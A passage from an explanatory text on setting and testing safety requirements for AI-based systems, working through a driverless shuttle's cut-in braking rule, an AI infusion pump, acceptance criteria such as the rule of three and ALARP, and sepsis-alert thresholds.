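The team draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what, with commands pointing down and feedback pointing up. In the shuttle, the driving software commands the brakes and receives speeds and positions from the sensors. Above it, a remote operator can request a stop. Each controller needs an accurate picture of what it controls, and the diagram often shows that some necessary feedback is missing. The shuttle's software has to protect standing passengers, for example, but no sensor reports whether anyone is standing.

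**Unsafe control actions.** The team takes each command and considers four ways in which it could cause a hazard. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, turns the results into sentences of the form "the controller shall" or "shall not". The brake command gives these:

| What is wrong with the command | Example on the shuttle | Requirement, still without numbers |
|---|---|---|
| It is missing | The software does not brake when a car cuts in [H-1] | The software shall brake when a car enters the lane and a collision would otherwise follow |
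| It causes the hazard itself | The software brakes at full force for a plastic bag [H-2] | The software shall not brake hard for objects that pose no danger |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | Braking starts half a second after the car has crossed the line [H-1] | The software shall start braking within a fixed time |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The software releases the brakes while the gap is still closing [H-1] | The software shall brake until the shuttle is no faster than the car |

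**Loss scenarios.** Finally, the team works out why each unsafe action might happen. Low sun may hide the car from the camera, or the software may treat the car's drift towards the line as ordinary wandering. Worn brakes may not respond properly to a correct command. Each scenario can lead to further requirements for sensors and maintenance as well as software.

*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which applies STPA to systems with machine-learned parts, describes the method as labour-intensive and dependent on experts. STPA also does not estimate how often a scenario will occur, so the maker needs other methods for that. The handbook states that the accident model behind STPA omits no causes, but the team can still fail to think of a cause that the model covers.

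Learned behaviour also makes it harder to know when the analysis is finished. *RL-STPA* (2026) adapts STPA to systems trained by trial and error. It leaves the definition of losses and hazards unchanged, but starts from an already trained system and adds a loop in which analysts develop and implement countermeasures.

### Putting numbers on the cut-in requirement

Time to collision (TTC) is the time until two vehicles would collide if neither changed speed. When one is following the other, it equals the gap between them divided by the difference in their speeds. Under the regulation, a driverless vehicle must avoid a collision with a car that cuts in if

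TTC > v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

The symbols have these meanings:

- TTC is the time to collision at the moment when the other car is more than 30 cm into the driverless vehicle's lane.
- v is the difference in speed, in metres per second, when the driverless vehicle is the faster one.
- β is the driverless vehicle's maximum deceleration. The regulation assumes 6 m/s² for belted passengers and, when a vehicle cuts in, 2.4 m/s² for standing or unbelted ones.
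- ρ is the time the vehicle needs to start emergency braking, assumed to be 0.1 seconds.
- τ is the time the brakes take to reach β, assumed to be 0.3 seconds with belted passengers and 0.12 seconds with standing ones.

The formula follows from ordinary braking physics. Assume that the other car holds its speed. For the first ρ seconds the shuttle does not brake, so the gap shrinks by vρ. The brakes then build up over τ seconds, which costs about as much distance as starting to brake τ/2 seconds later, or vτ/2. At full braking, the gap shrinks by another v²/(2β) before the two speeds match. To avoid a collision, the shuttle needs

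gap > v²/(2β) + vρ + vτ/2

Dividing both sides by v gives the rule.

Now suppose that a car pulls out almost from rest in front of a shuttle travelling at 60 km/h, which is 16.67 m/s. With belted passengers, the threshold is

16.67/(2 × 6) + 0.1 + 0.3/2 = 1.39 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 1.64 seconds

With standing passengers, it is

16.67/(2 × 2.4) + 0.1 + 0.12/2 = 3.47 + 0.10 + 0.06 = 3.63 seconds

The shuttle needs a margin of about 61 m if someone may be standing in the aisle and about 27 m otherwise, even though the road, the software and the other car are the same.

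The larger number makes the duty less strict, because the vehicle is required to avoid fewer collisions. If the car cuts in 40 m ahead, a shuttle with belted passengers must avoid it, while one with standing passengers need not. The second shuttle may switch from avoiding a collision to reducing its severity only if its maker can show that this is safer for everyone involved. Even so, a shuttle with standing passengers can meet the rule and still hit a car that one with belted passengers would have avoided.

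A careful maker would therefore revisit the operating limits, and could require seat belts or lower the speed. With standing passengers, the threshold falls to 1.64 seconds only when the difference in speed is about 26 km/h. The regulation makes a different trade-off when a pedestrian or cyclist is in danger. It then sets the assumed braking at 6 m/s² even with standing passengers, although some of them may fall.

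The rule also applies in all environmental conditions. On packed snow, however, a vehicle may be able to brake at only about 3 m/s², half the figure assumed for belted passengers. Driving more slowly doesn't solve this, because the legal threshold falls with speed too. On a literal reading, the maker has to exclude snow from the ODD or show that the vehicle can steer around the other car. The regulation allows other parameters if the maker documents its assumptions, shows that they are safe and supports them with data from vehicles in use.

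The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which amended the rules in March, did not change the cut-in formula but added a much stricter rule for automated valet parking. The car must avoid all collisions with anything on its path or cutting into it. The legislators could demand this because the ODD is so narrow. The car may never exceed 30 km/h, and the manufacturer must choose a lower maximum if the parking area calls for one. Using the braking figures for belted passengers, a car needs about 8 m to stop from 30 km/h but only 1.3 m from 10 km/h. Because a child can step out from between parked cars in a garage, the requirement to avoid all collisions in effect limits the car's speed.

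### Stopping at the edge of the ODD

These numbers apply only inside the ODD, so the vehicle also needs a requirement for what it does at the boundary. Under the regulation, it must detect when an ODD condition is no longer met and be able to anticipate this. At the boundary, it must carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a stable, stopped state called a minimal risk condition. It should brake at no more than 4 m/s², except after a severe failure, and stop in the safest possible place given the traffic and the road. It may set off again only when its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause of the manoeuvre is gone.

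The shuttle needs to anticipate because of its braking distance. From 60 km/h, a stop at 4 m/s² takes about 35 m. At 2.4 m/s², the general comfort limit for vehicles with standing passengers, it takes 58 m. A shuttle whose ODD allowed visibility as low as 50 m could therefore be unable to stop gently within the distance it can see. The 100 m limit leaves some margin.

The maker also has to turn "safest possible place" into a testable requirement. A stopped shuttle is a hazard on a level crossing, or in a traffic lane in fog, where following drivers see it late. On a fixed route, the maker can mark the places where the shuttle must never stop and require it to start the manoeuvre early enough to avoid stopping there.

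Fog is harder to detect reliably, but a fixed route makes visibility simple to measure. The shuttle's map already includes the position of every signpost, so conventional software can record how far away each one is when the sensors first detect it. If that distance falls below 100 m, visibility is probably too poor, whatever the cause.

### Deciding who or what meets each requirement

A requirement can be assigned to the learned component, a runtime check, a person or the operating manual. The learned component should get the tasks that nobody can write down as rules, such as recognising a car that is edging over the line. It still needs a requirement of its own, which here comes from the cut-in calculation. The detector has to find cars out to at least 61 m if passengers are standing, or 27 m if they are belted. The cut-in rule covers only cars that were visible for at least 0.72 seconds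 before they crossed, so the detector can take no longer than that. The maker must then set how often the detector may miss a car in each condition in the ODD, such as rain or darkness.

A runtime check, which Bloomfield and Rushby call a guard, is a small conventional program that compares a measurement with a limit and intervenes if the limit is crossed. They argue that if engineers can give only weak assurance for a component, the design must generally include another component to compensate. They criticise AI developers for relying on adjustments to the model itself, which they compare to "the fox guarding the henhouse". On the shuttle, a guard could use radar to calculate the time to collision and apply the brakes regardless of what the learned software outputs. The guard should not depend on the same camera as that software, because low sun could make both fail. A false alarm would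 throw standing passengers forward, so the guard also needs its own entry in the hazard analysis.

People are poorly suited to tasks that must be done within a few seconds. Elsewhere in its traffic rules, the regulation assumes that other drivers take 1.5 seconds to react, against 0.1 seconds for the automated system. Using 1.5 seconds in the cut-in formula for belted passengers at 60 km/h raises the threshold from 1.64 to 3.04 seconds. The regulation also doesn't let the shuttle's on-board or remote operators drive it. They can request a stop, or confirm a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes while it is standing still. Requirements should assign people slower tasks like these, and people need the right information and the authority to act on it.

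The operating manual covers what only the operator can do, such as cleaning sensors, inspecting brakes and cancelling the service when ice is forecast. The regulation requires it to specify speed and weather restrictions, maintenance and any staff needed for safe operation. The maker submits it with the application, and it becomes an annex to the approval certificate. In keeping with ISO/IEC's order of priority, a maker should rely on the manual only where a design change or a guard cannot control the risk.

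### An AI-controlled infusion pump

Infusion pumps deliver drugs and fluids into a patient's vein at a controlled rate. *A review of human factors and infusion pumps* cites a 2010 summit, organised by the FDA and a medical instrumentation association, that highlighted 56,000 reported infusion incidents and 710 deaths. Many of the serious events came from errors in using the pumps. Current "smart" pumps already have a form of runtime check. *Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units* describes how each hospital loads a library of drugs with dose limits, and the pump alerts staff when someone programs a dose outside those limits.

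A pump that chose the dose itself would need more than this. The University of York's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems (SAM)* project studied such pumps in intensive care. In the University of York's *Validation of safety requirements*, the project team recommends developing and checking requirements with staff, through interviews, simulations and feedback on prototypes, though not as the only method. The resulting requirements include these:

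- Clinicians must be able to stay in charge, for example through a manual override.
- Alerts must make staff aware of what the AI is doing, and the design must specify when an alert sounds.
- The system must avoid overloading staff with alerts.
- Staff must keep the skills to take over if the system fails.

These aims are sensible, but none is yet specific enough for a tester to fail a pump on it. To show how to make them testable, suppose the pump adjusts noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure, for adults in intensive care. The patient could receive too much of the drug for their blood pressure (H-1) or too little (H-2), and either hazard can kill. The time limits and counts below are invented, and clinicians would have to set the real ones.

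| Requirement | Hazard | Who or what meets it |
|---|---|---|
| When a nurse presses the override, the pump shall switch to the nurse's chosen dose within 1 second and ignore the learned component until a nurse re-enables it | H-1, H-2 | The nurse, through the pump's conventional software |
| When the blood pressure signal has been missing for 10 seconds, the pump shall hold the last dose it gave on a valid signal and sound an alarm | H-1, H-2 | A runtime check |
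| In a 12-hour shift, the pump shall sound no more than six alarms that need no action | H-1, H-2, because staff start to ignore alarms | The alarm software |
| Each nurse shall practise a manual takeover before first using the pump and every six months afterwards | H-1, H-2 | The hospital, under the operating manual |
| When mean blood pressure is above 95 mmHg, the pump shall not give more than 0.65 micrograms per kilogram per minute unless a doctor has set a higher target for the patient | H-1 | A runtime check |

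A shuttle can usually stop when it loses a signal, but if a pump stops delivering noradrenaline, the patient's blood pressure may collapse. The pump's maker therefore has to work out the safest response to a lost signal for each drug.

The dose limit in the last row comes from research on the AI Clinician, a learned system that recommends fluids and blood pressure drugs for sepsis. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, applied AMLAS, a method for building safety arguments about machine learning. They defined four hazardous decisions, such as giving the maximum dose to a patient with high blood pressure, and retrained the system with a penalty for each. They then compared its recommendations with what doctors had done, using 984,269 decision points from intensive care records:

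| Decision-maker | Hazardous decisions |
|---|---|
| Doctors | 21,489 |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 |
| AI Clinician retrained with penalties | 18,929 |

Retraining helped a little but left almost 19,000 hazardous recommendations. A penalty only makes a learned system less likely to make a hazardous decision, whereas a runtime check can rule that decision out. To block an overdose, the check only has to compare the dose and the blood pressure with a fixed threshold for each. Undertreatment is harder to block, but a check can at least sound an alarm.

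Hard limits are difficult to choose. Festor and colleagues point out that there is no agreed threshold for high or low blood pressure, and that some patients with brain injuries need high blood pressure. When patients had very low pressure, doctors made the "hazardous" choice of little or no treatment 53.7% of the time. Some of these choices were probably mistakes, but others may have been reasonable for patients who were otherwise well. A limit that doctors break more than half the time may be wrong, so the dose requirement in the table lets a doctor set a different target.

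### Keeping each requirement traceable

A large system can have thousands of requirements, and after a year or two nobody remembers the reason for all of them. Traceability means that each requirement carries a link to the hazard it controls, and each hazard a link to its loss. The STPA labels do this with very little effort. For the shuttle, one chain looks like this:

| Label | Content | Traces to |
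|---|---|---|
| L-1 | Death or injury | |
| H-1 | The shuttle is too close to another road user for its speed | L-1 |
| SC-1 | The shuttle must keep enough distance for its speed | H-1 |
| UCA-1 | The software does not brake when a car cuts in | H-1 |
| R-1 | The shuttle shall avoid the car if TTC exceeds 3.63 seconds at a speed difference of 60 km/h | SC-1, UCA-1 |
| R-1.1 | The detector shall report cars in the next lane out to at least 61 m | R-1 |
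| R-1.2 | The operator shall clean the forward sensors before each day's service | R-1 |

The links are most useful when something changes. If the operator makes seat belts compulsory, the team can follow them to find that the threshold in R-1 falls to 1.64 seconds and the range in R-1.1 falls to 27 m. If another operator buys the belted version and lets people stand, the team can use the same links to find which requirements no longer hold.

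Reading the links between hazards and requirements in both directions also reveals gaps. A hazard with no linked requirement has no safeguard, while a requirement with no linked hazard is either unnecessary or protects against a danger nobody recorded, and an engineer may later delete it to save money. Keeping the links up to date is tedious, and *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) presents a tool that uses a language model to help. Someone who understands the hazard still needs to check any link such a tool suggests.

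### Tests of a good requirement

A good safety requirement specifies when it applies, how much is enough, what the system does, who or what is responsible, and how anyone could show that it has been met. The cut-in requirement does all of this:

| Test | The cut-in requirement with standing passengers |
|---|---|
| Condition | A car moves more than 30 cm into the lane after at least 0.72 seconds in view |
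| Bound | TTC above 3.63 seconds at a speed difference of 60 km/h |
| Response | The shuttle avoids a collision |
| Owner | The driving software, with the radar guard as a backup |
| Evidence | Track tests and simulations just above the threshold, across the ODD |

Many published requirements for medical AI fall well short of this. García-Gómez and colleagues propose fourteen as high-level specifications, including a "bias check", "explainable AI" and an "AI passport" that describes the system. The list is useful for deciding what functions to include, but one of their examples shows why a maker has to go further. A laboratory reports creatinine, a measure of kidney function, in micromoles per litre when the software expects milligrams per decilitre. They propose that the passport describe the correct unit. A normal result of 80 micromoles per litre would be an impossible value if read as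 milligrams per decilitre, so a stronger requirement would make the software reject any creatinine value above a fixed limit and ask for the unit.

A common mistake is to use a benchmark score in place of a requirement, as in "the detector shall reach 95% accuracy". This sets a bound but no operating condition or response, and a high average can hide failures in fog, as it did for the invented pedestrian detector described earlier. A fleet-wide target, such as the regulation's indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, also doesn't specify when the shuttle must brake. Scores and targets are useful as evidence or as overall goals once the specific requirements exist.

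Makers also set limits that depend on conditions the system cannot sense. A pump's instructions might exclude patients with severe kidney disease, but that information is in the patient's record. *Theoretical applications of artificial intelligence in smart infusion pump technology* (Mamdani, Walker and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 9% to 15% of US hospitals have connected their pumps to patient records. In the other hospitals, the limit works only if a nurse checks for the disease. The maker can add the connection, make the check a formal step for the nurse, or design for the worst case, as the shuttle's maker did with standing passengers.

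The European Commission's parking rules address this problem by requiring the maker to declare the smallest vulnerable road user that the car can detect and react to. The tests then use an object of that size. If that size is larger than a toddler, everyone knows before the system opens that the garage has to keep toddlers away from the cars.

Missing a hazard is the most dangerous failure, because the hazard can stay uncontrolled even if every later step goes perfectly. The software in the Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a marked crossing. The EU regulation's sample list of events now includes this case. The regulation also directs makers to combine expert knowledge with recorded data when they look for scenarios, and not to limit themselves to values that have already occurred. No method can prove that a list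 of hazards is complete, so the team has to reopen it whenever a test, a nurse or a near miss reveals a new one.

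## Deciding how safe is safe enough

A shuttle that meets all its requirements still carries some risk. The maker therefore needs an acceptance criterion, a level of risk or performance that it must show the system meets. It has to set this level before testing, because a team that has seen the results can nearly always find some measure on which its system passes.

### Choosing a criterion before testing

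Under the EU's rules for driverless vehicles, the manufacturer sets its own criterion for acceptable safety. The European Commission requires it to consider accident data where available, the performance of competent and careful drivers, and the state of the art. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024) gives guidance on setting the criterion. The manufacturer picks a comparable existing service, such as a bus on a similar route, and works out how dangerous that service is now. It then chooses a metric, such as deaths, injuries or collisions, sets a threshold and justifies the choice.

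The unit used to measure risk can change the result of a safety comparison. A limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour allows 2 deaths per billion kilometres at an average of 50 km/h, but 5 at 20 km/h. A slow shuttle can therefore meet an hourly limit and still kill more people per kilometre than a faster bus that only just meets it.

*Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) distinguishes global criteria, which cover all of a vehicle's driving, from criteria for a single scenario. The EU regulation contains some single-scenario criteria. For example, a vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at no more than 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the vehicle must slow by at least 20 km/h before any impact.

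*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes how to get from scenarios to a global figure. For each scenario, the maker multiplies how often it occurs by the probability of a crash and the severity of the outcome, then adds up the results. Suppose that a car cuts in once every 10 hours, that one cut-in in a million ends in a crash, and that one such crash in 50 kills someone:

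0.1 × 10⁻⁶ × 0.02 = 2 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour

Cut-ins would then use 2% of a limit of 10⁻⁷. The maker must leave some of the limit unused for scenarios nobody has thought of.

Industries have settled on different kinds of criterion:

| Criterion | Where it is used | The case for it |
|---|---|---|
| Safer than the average human | Some proposals for self-driving cars | Deaths fall if the system replaces average driving |
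| No worse than a competent and careful human | UN and British rules for self-driving vehicles | It holds machines to the standard that the law expects of people |
| A fixed failure rate | Aviation | Engineers can design to a number, and it is the same for every maker |
| As low as reasonably practicable | British health and safety law | Makers must adopt affordable improvements even after they reach a target |
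| Benefit outweighs risk | Medicine | Patients can have a risky treatment if they would be worse off without it |

### Which human driver

Under the EU regulation, a driverless vehicle poses an unreasonable risk if the overall risk to its occupants and other road users is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the ODD. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) note in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* that the regulation never defines risk itself, but they still favour a relative standard like this one. A law that demanded zero risk could keep automated vehicles off the road, because a vehicle cautious enough to satisfy it would provide very little mobility.

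A footnote in the regulation gives an indicative criterion for market entry of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in 10 million hours. The figure is based on EU accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars, and manufacturers may use another metric if they can justify it. Ciuffo and colleagues note that these data do not separate competent and careful drivers from other drivers. The figure is therefore closer to a standard of average driving. The European Commission left it unchanged when it amended the rules in March 2026.

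The average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Suppose such drivers account for 10% of the hours driven and 40% of the deaths. The other drivers then account for 60% of the deaths in 90% of the hours, so their death rate is two-thirds of the average. Holding the shuttle to their standard would lower the limit from 10⁻⁷ to about 6.7 × 10⁻⁸.

The UN regulation on automated driving, adopted in June, uses the stricter comparison. It requires automated systems to perform at least as well as a competent human driver (UN News, 2026). A parallel draft of a global technical regulation sets no single performance figure, according to the law firm Sidley's note *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The UK government's consultation on safety principles, *Automated vehicles* (2026), proposes the same "careful and competent" standard for Great Britain. In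 an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents supported this standard and 39% opposed it. Some critics thought it was too low for machines that never get tired, and others doubted that the machines could meet it.

"Careful and competent" is already the legal benchmark for human drivers, as the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* notes, but nobody has turned it into a number. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a definition based on drivers good enough to start training as driving examiners. A British proposal for UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), which would accompany the UN regulation, lets the manufacturer choose the method, which could be comparing the vehicle with a model of a reference driver or assessing behaviours such as anticipating hazards.

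The UK government prefers to judge the safety of self-driving vehicles by their behaviour and has decided against a numerical target. Early fleets will be too small to give statistically significant results, police collision data are unreliable in some areas, and casualty figures are available only after a vehicle is on the road. The government reasons that a fleet will be as safe as careful and competent drivers if each vehicle behaves like one. This is a weak assumption for learned components, because a vehicle could satisfy a driving examiner and still fail to detect a pedestrian whom any human would see. Behaviour is a practical test before approval, but casualties still need to be counted afterwards, and British law requires an annual assessment of the fleet's safety.

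### How much driving would prove it

A maker that does choose a numerical criterion can calculate how much driving it would take to demonstrate it. Suppose that deaths occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of no deaths in n hours is e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a run this long without a death would have had only a 5% chance:

e^(−λn) = 0.05

λn = ln 20 ≈ 3

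λ ≈ 3/n

Under the statistical rule of three, the maker needs 3/10⁻⁷, or 30 million, hours of driving without a death to show with 95% confidence that the death rate is below 10⁻⁷ per hour. At an average of 50 km/h, that is 1.5 billion km. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles, each driving 20 hours a day, would take about four years to cover that distance.

If one death occurs, the maker has to use the probability of at most one death, and solves e^(−λn)(1 + λn) = 0.05. This gives λn ≈ 4.74, so the driving needed rises by more than half:

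| Deaths | Hours needed to show a rate below 10⁻⁷ | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 million | 1.5 billion km |
| 1 | 47 million | 2.4 billion km |
| 2 | 63 million | 3.1 billion km |

One death in 30 million hours does not show that the vehicle is too dangerous. The best estimate of its rate is 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, a third of the limit, but the upper bound is 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, which is above the limit. Even a good vehicle can easily fail this test. One whose true rate is a third of the limit has only a 37% chance of getting through 30 million hours without a death.

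The calculation also assumes that the software and the roads stay the same for four years, which is unrealistic. Makers therefore also look at more frequent events. Waymo, for example, compares its injury crashes with those of human drivers. If injuries are 100 times as common as deaths, the same calculation needs 300,000 hours instead of 30 million. But the result then applies only to injuries, and an automated vehicle might have few minor crashes but an unusually high share of fatal ones.

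### Aviation's fixed failure rates

Aviation has the strictest numerical criteria, and they depend on how bad the outcome would be. The American circular *AC 25.1309-1* links each class of severity to a permitted probability, and Sofema Aviation (2024), a training company, gives the ranges in figures:

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | A significant increase in the crew's workload | 10⁻⁵ |
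| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ |

Minor failures are allowed to be more frequent. The International Federation of Airworthiness gives a rate of one per 1,000 flight hours under European rules for vertical take-off aircraft. A further rule is that no single fault may cause a catastrophic failure, however unlikely the fault is.

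The 10⁻⁹ figure came from a rough calculation. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft system failures caused about a tenth of these accidents, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the 10⁻⁷ equally among them, which gave 10⁻⁹ per hour for each.

By the rule of three, testing for this rate would take 3 billion flight hours, so engineers calculate the rate instead. If each of two independent computers fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Conventional software does not wear out, so aviation regulators don't ask for its failure rate. They require a development process in which engineers trace the code to written requirements and test it against them, and the process must be more rigorous when a failure would be more severe.

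Neither method works well for a learned component. Two networks trained on similar images may miss the same pedestrian, so multiplying their error rates gives a combined rate that is far too low. Engineers also cannot trace what a network has learned back to written requirements. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, has therefore proposed to start by limiting how critical an AI system's function may be, and to bar safety-related systems from learning in service.

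Aircraft designers can follow this approach because an airliner can fly without learned components in its most critical functions, but a driverless car needs them to detect pedestrians. Its maker can still borrow the principles that worse outcomes must be rarer and that no single fault may cause a catastrophe. The shuttle's radar guard is one safeguard against such a catastrophe.

### As low as reasonably practicable

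A fixed rate gives a maker no reason to improve a system that already meets it. British health and safety law addresses this by requiring employers to reduce risk to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). They must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

Suppose an operator runs 1,500 shuttles for 4,000 hours a year each over ten years, a total of 60 million hours. At 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, it can expect six deaths. Adding a second radar would cost £2,000 per shuttle, or £3 million in all, and prevent two of those deaths, at £1.5 million per death prevented. The British government values preventing a road death at more than £2 million in its appraisals, so under ALARP the operator should fit the radar even though the shuttles already meet the EU's indicative figure.

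ALARP doesn't give testers a numerical target in advance, and a dangerous design could pass if every improvement to it were expensive. The British safety regulator therefore combines ALARP with an upper limit, and has suggested that a risk of death above about 1 in 10,000 a year is intolerable for members of the public, whatever it would cost to reduce.

### Benefit against risk in medicine

ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, sets no numerical limit on risk. The manufacturer defines its own criteria for acceptable risk and reduces each risk. If a residual risk still fails the criteria and further reduction is not practicable, the manufacturer may consider whether the medical benefit outweighs it. For example, a ventilator can injure the lungs, but without it the patient may die. This reasoning is easier to accept in medicine than on the road, because the patient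 who bears the risk also gets the benefit, while a robotaxi puts pedestrians at risk who gain nothing from the ride.

For a diagnostic system, benefit and risk both depend on the alarm threshold. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition for whom the system raises an alarm. Specificity is the share of patients without it for whom the system stays silent. Prevalence is the share of all patients who have the condition. The share of alarms that are right, called the positive predictive value, is

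(sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

On a general ward where 2% of patients develop sepsis, an alert with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% would catch 16 of the 20 cases among 1,000 patients. It would also sound for 98 of the 980 patients without sepsis, so only 16 of its 114 alarms, or 14%, would be right. An outside study found a similar share for a widely used sepsis model from Epic, an American medical records company. In an intensive care unit where 20% of patients develop sepsis, 67% of the same alert's alarms would be right.

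The hospital could raise the threshold so that the alert sounds only for higher scores. Suppose that this lowers the sensitivity to 60% and raises the specificity to 98%:

| Per 1,000 patients | Cases caught | Cases missed | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General ward, low threshold | 16 | 4 | 98 | 14% |
| General ward, high threshold | 12 | 8 | 20 | 38% |
| Intensive care, low threshold | 160 | 40 | 80 | 67% |
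| Intensive care, high threshold | 120 | 80 | 16 | 88% |

On the general ward, the higher threshold avoids about 20 false alarms for each additional case it misses, but in intensive care it avoids fewer than two. If the clinicians would accept up to ten false alarms to catch one more case, they should choose the high threshold on the ward and the low one in intensive care.

A single accuracy figure would not show this. A useful criterion for the alert would set a minimum sensitivity and a maximum number of false alarms per nurse per shift for each type of ward. Clinicians need to help set these limits, because the right values depend on how harmful a late diagnosis is and how many alarms staff can investigate.

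### Harm that averages hide

Overall figures can also hide harm to a particular group. Suppose the sepsis alert catches 85% of cases in most patients but only 55% in those with weakened immune systems, who may not develop a fever. If these patients account for one in six cases, overall sensitivity is still 80%.

On the road, too, total deaths can fall while deaths in one group rise. Imagine that a switch to driverless vehicles cuts deaths among vehicle occupants from 70 to 30 a year but raises pedestrian deaths from 30 to 45. Total deaths fall by a quarter, but pedestrian deaths rise by 50%. RoSPA, a British safety charity, warns that aggregate comparisons with human drivers "risk masking important differences".

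Read literally, the EU's definition of unreasonable risk would allow this outcome, because it compares the overall risk for everyone. Another rule in the regulation gives pedestrians some protection by forbidding the vehicle to put the lives of people inside it ahead of those outside. The British draft goes further and says that self-driving vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users".

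A separate criterion for each group is the obvious remedy, but it makes the statistical problem worse. If pedestrians account for a fifth of the permitted deaths, their limit is 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, and by the rule of three, demonstrating it would take 150 million hours without a pedestrian death. Makers can realistically check each group only by using more frequent events, such as injuries and near misses, and scenario tests like the one for crossing pedestrians. Checking a medical system by group is much easier, because a hospital can measure sensitivity separately for any group with enough recorded cases.

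### The cost of waiting

A strict criterion can also lead to more deaths if it delays a system that would save lives. The UK government gives this as a reason for not setting the standard above that of a careful and competent driver. Suppose human-driven services cause 10⁻⁷ deaths per vehicle-hour, and 100,000 driverless vehicles, each running 4,000 hours a year, would halve that rate. Each year of delay would then result in 20 additional deaths.

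This argument assumes that the vehicles are safer, which nobody yet knows. If their rate were double the human rate, releasing them would cause 40 additional deaths a year. Public reaction also matters, because an early fatal failure could set back a technology that would later have saved lives. Ciuffo and colleagues advise that manufacturers may consider the public's low tolerance for crashes by automated vehicles, and suggest making the criterion stricter over time.

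A limited release reduces the harm from misjudging a system's safety in either direction. The EU has allowed driverless vehicles but capped registrations at 1,500 a year for each type, and the European Commission has chosen automated parking as the first use for which to lift the cap. With 1,500 vehicles, a fleet twice as dangerous as human drivers would cause about 0.6 additional deaths a year instead of 40. The fleet would drive 6 million hours a year, which is far too little to establish its death rate. But if human-driven services injure 100 times as many people as they kill, they would cause about 60 injuries in that many hours, so a fleet that caused 120 would stand out within a year.

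## Gathering evidence that the requirements are met

Once the maker has fixed its requirements and acceptance criteria, it has to show that the system meets them. It starts with evidence that is cheap and cannot hurt anyone, such as tests on recorded data, and exposes people to the system only when the earlier results justify it. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a review of software for choosing heart rhythm drugs, sets out an order that would suit most medical AI:

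1. Tests on existing records while the model is in development
2. Tests on records from other places and later dates
3. Silent running, in which the system works on live patients but nobody sees its output
4. A small study of how clinicians use it
5. A randomised trial against ordinary care
6. Surveillance after release

A driverless vehicle goes through a similar sequence, from recorded data and simulation to test tracks and then public roads.

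### What the data must contain

The data largely determine what a learned component does, so they need their own requirements, starting with coverage. Suppose the shuttle's maker divides its operating conditions into four kinds of weather, three light levels and five types of road user, which gives 60 combinations. If the detector may miss no more than one road user in 1,000 in each combination, the rule of three calls for about 3,000 separate encounters per combination without a miss, or 180,000 in all. The maker will record enough encounters with cars in dry daylight within weeks, but enough encounters with cyclists in heavy rain at night could take years, so it has to stage those, simulate them or remove the condition from the ODD.

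Labels are the answers that a model is trained on and scored against. The maker has to define them in writing and measure how often labellers make mistakes. If labellers overlook 1% of pedestrians in a set of images, the test cannot demonstrate a miss rate of one in 1,000. The errors also tend to make the software look better than it is, because the detector will probably miss the same pedestrian that a labeller overlooks in fog, and the test then records no failure.

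The test data must also be independent of the training data. It must come from different patients, hospitals, routes and days, and the developers must not be able to see it while they are still adjusting the model.

Finally, each group that matters needs enough cases. If a system catches a share s of n cases, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n)

The sepsis alert, for example, has a sensitivity of 80%, and patients with weakened immune systems make up one in six sepsis cases. At a prevalence of 2%, a test on 10,000 ward patients would include about 200 sepsis cases, which gives a tolerable overall margin of error of 6 percentage points. But only about 33 of those cases would be in patients with weakened immune systems. The margin for that group would be 14 points, so the alert could be catching two-thirds of their cases or nearly all. Narrowing the margin to 5 points would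 require 250 cases in the group, and therefore about 75,000 ward patients. The maker could test fewer ward patients by finding additional cases on cancer and transplant wards, as long as those patients resemble the ones on the general ward.

### Outside tests of the Epic sepsis model

Developers usually first test a medical model on records from the hospitals that supplied its training data. External validation repeats the test on records from other hospitals, preferably run by different people. The best-known external validation examined a sepsis model from Epic, the medical records company. Hundreds of American hospitals had adopted the model before anyone outside the company examined it thoroughly.

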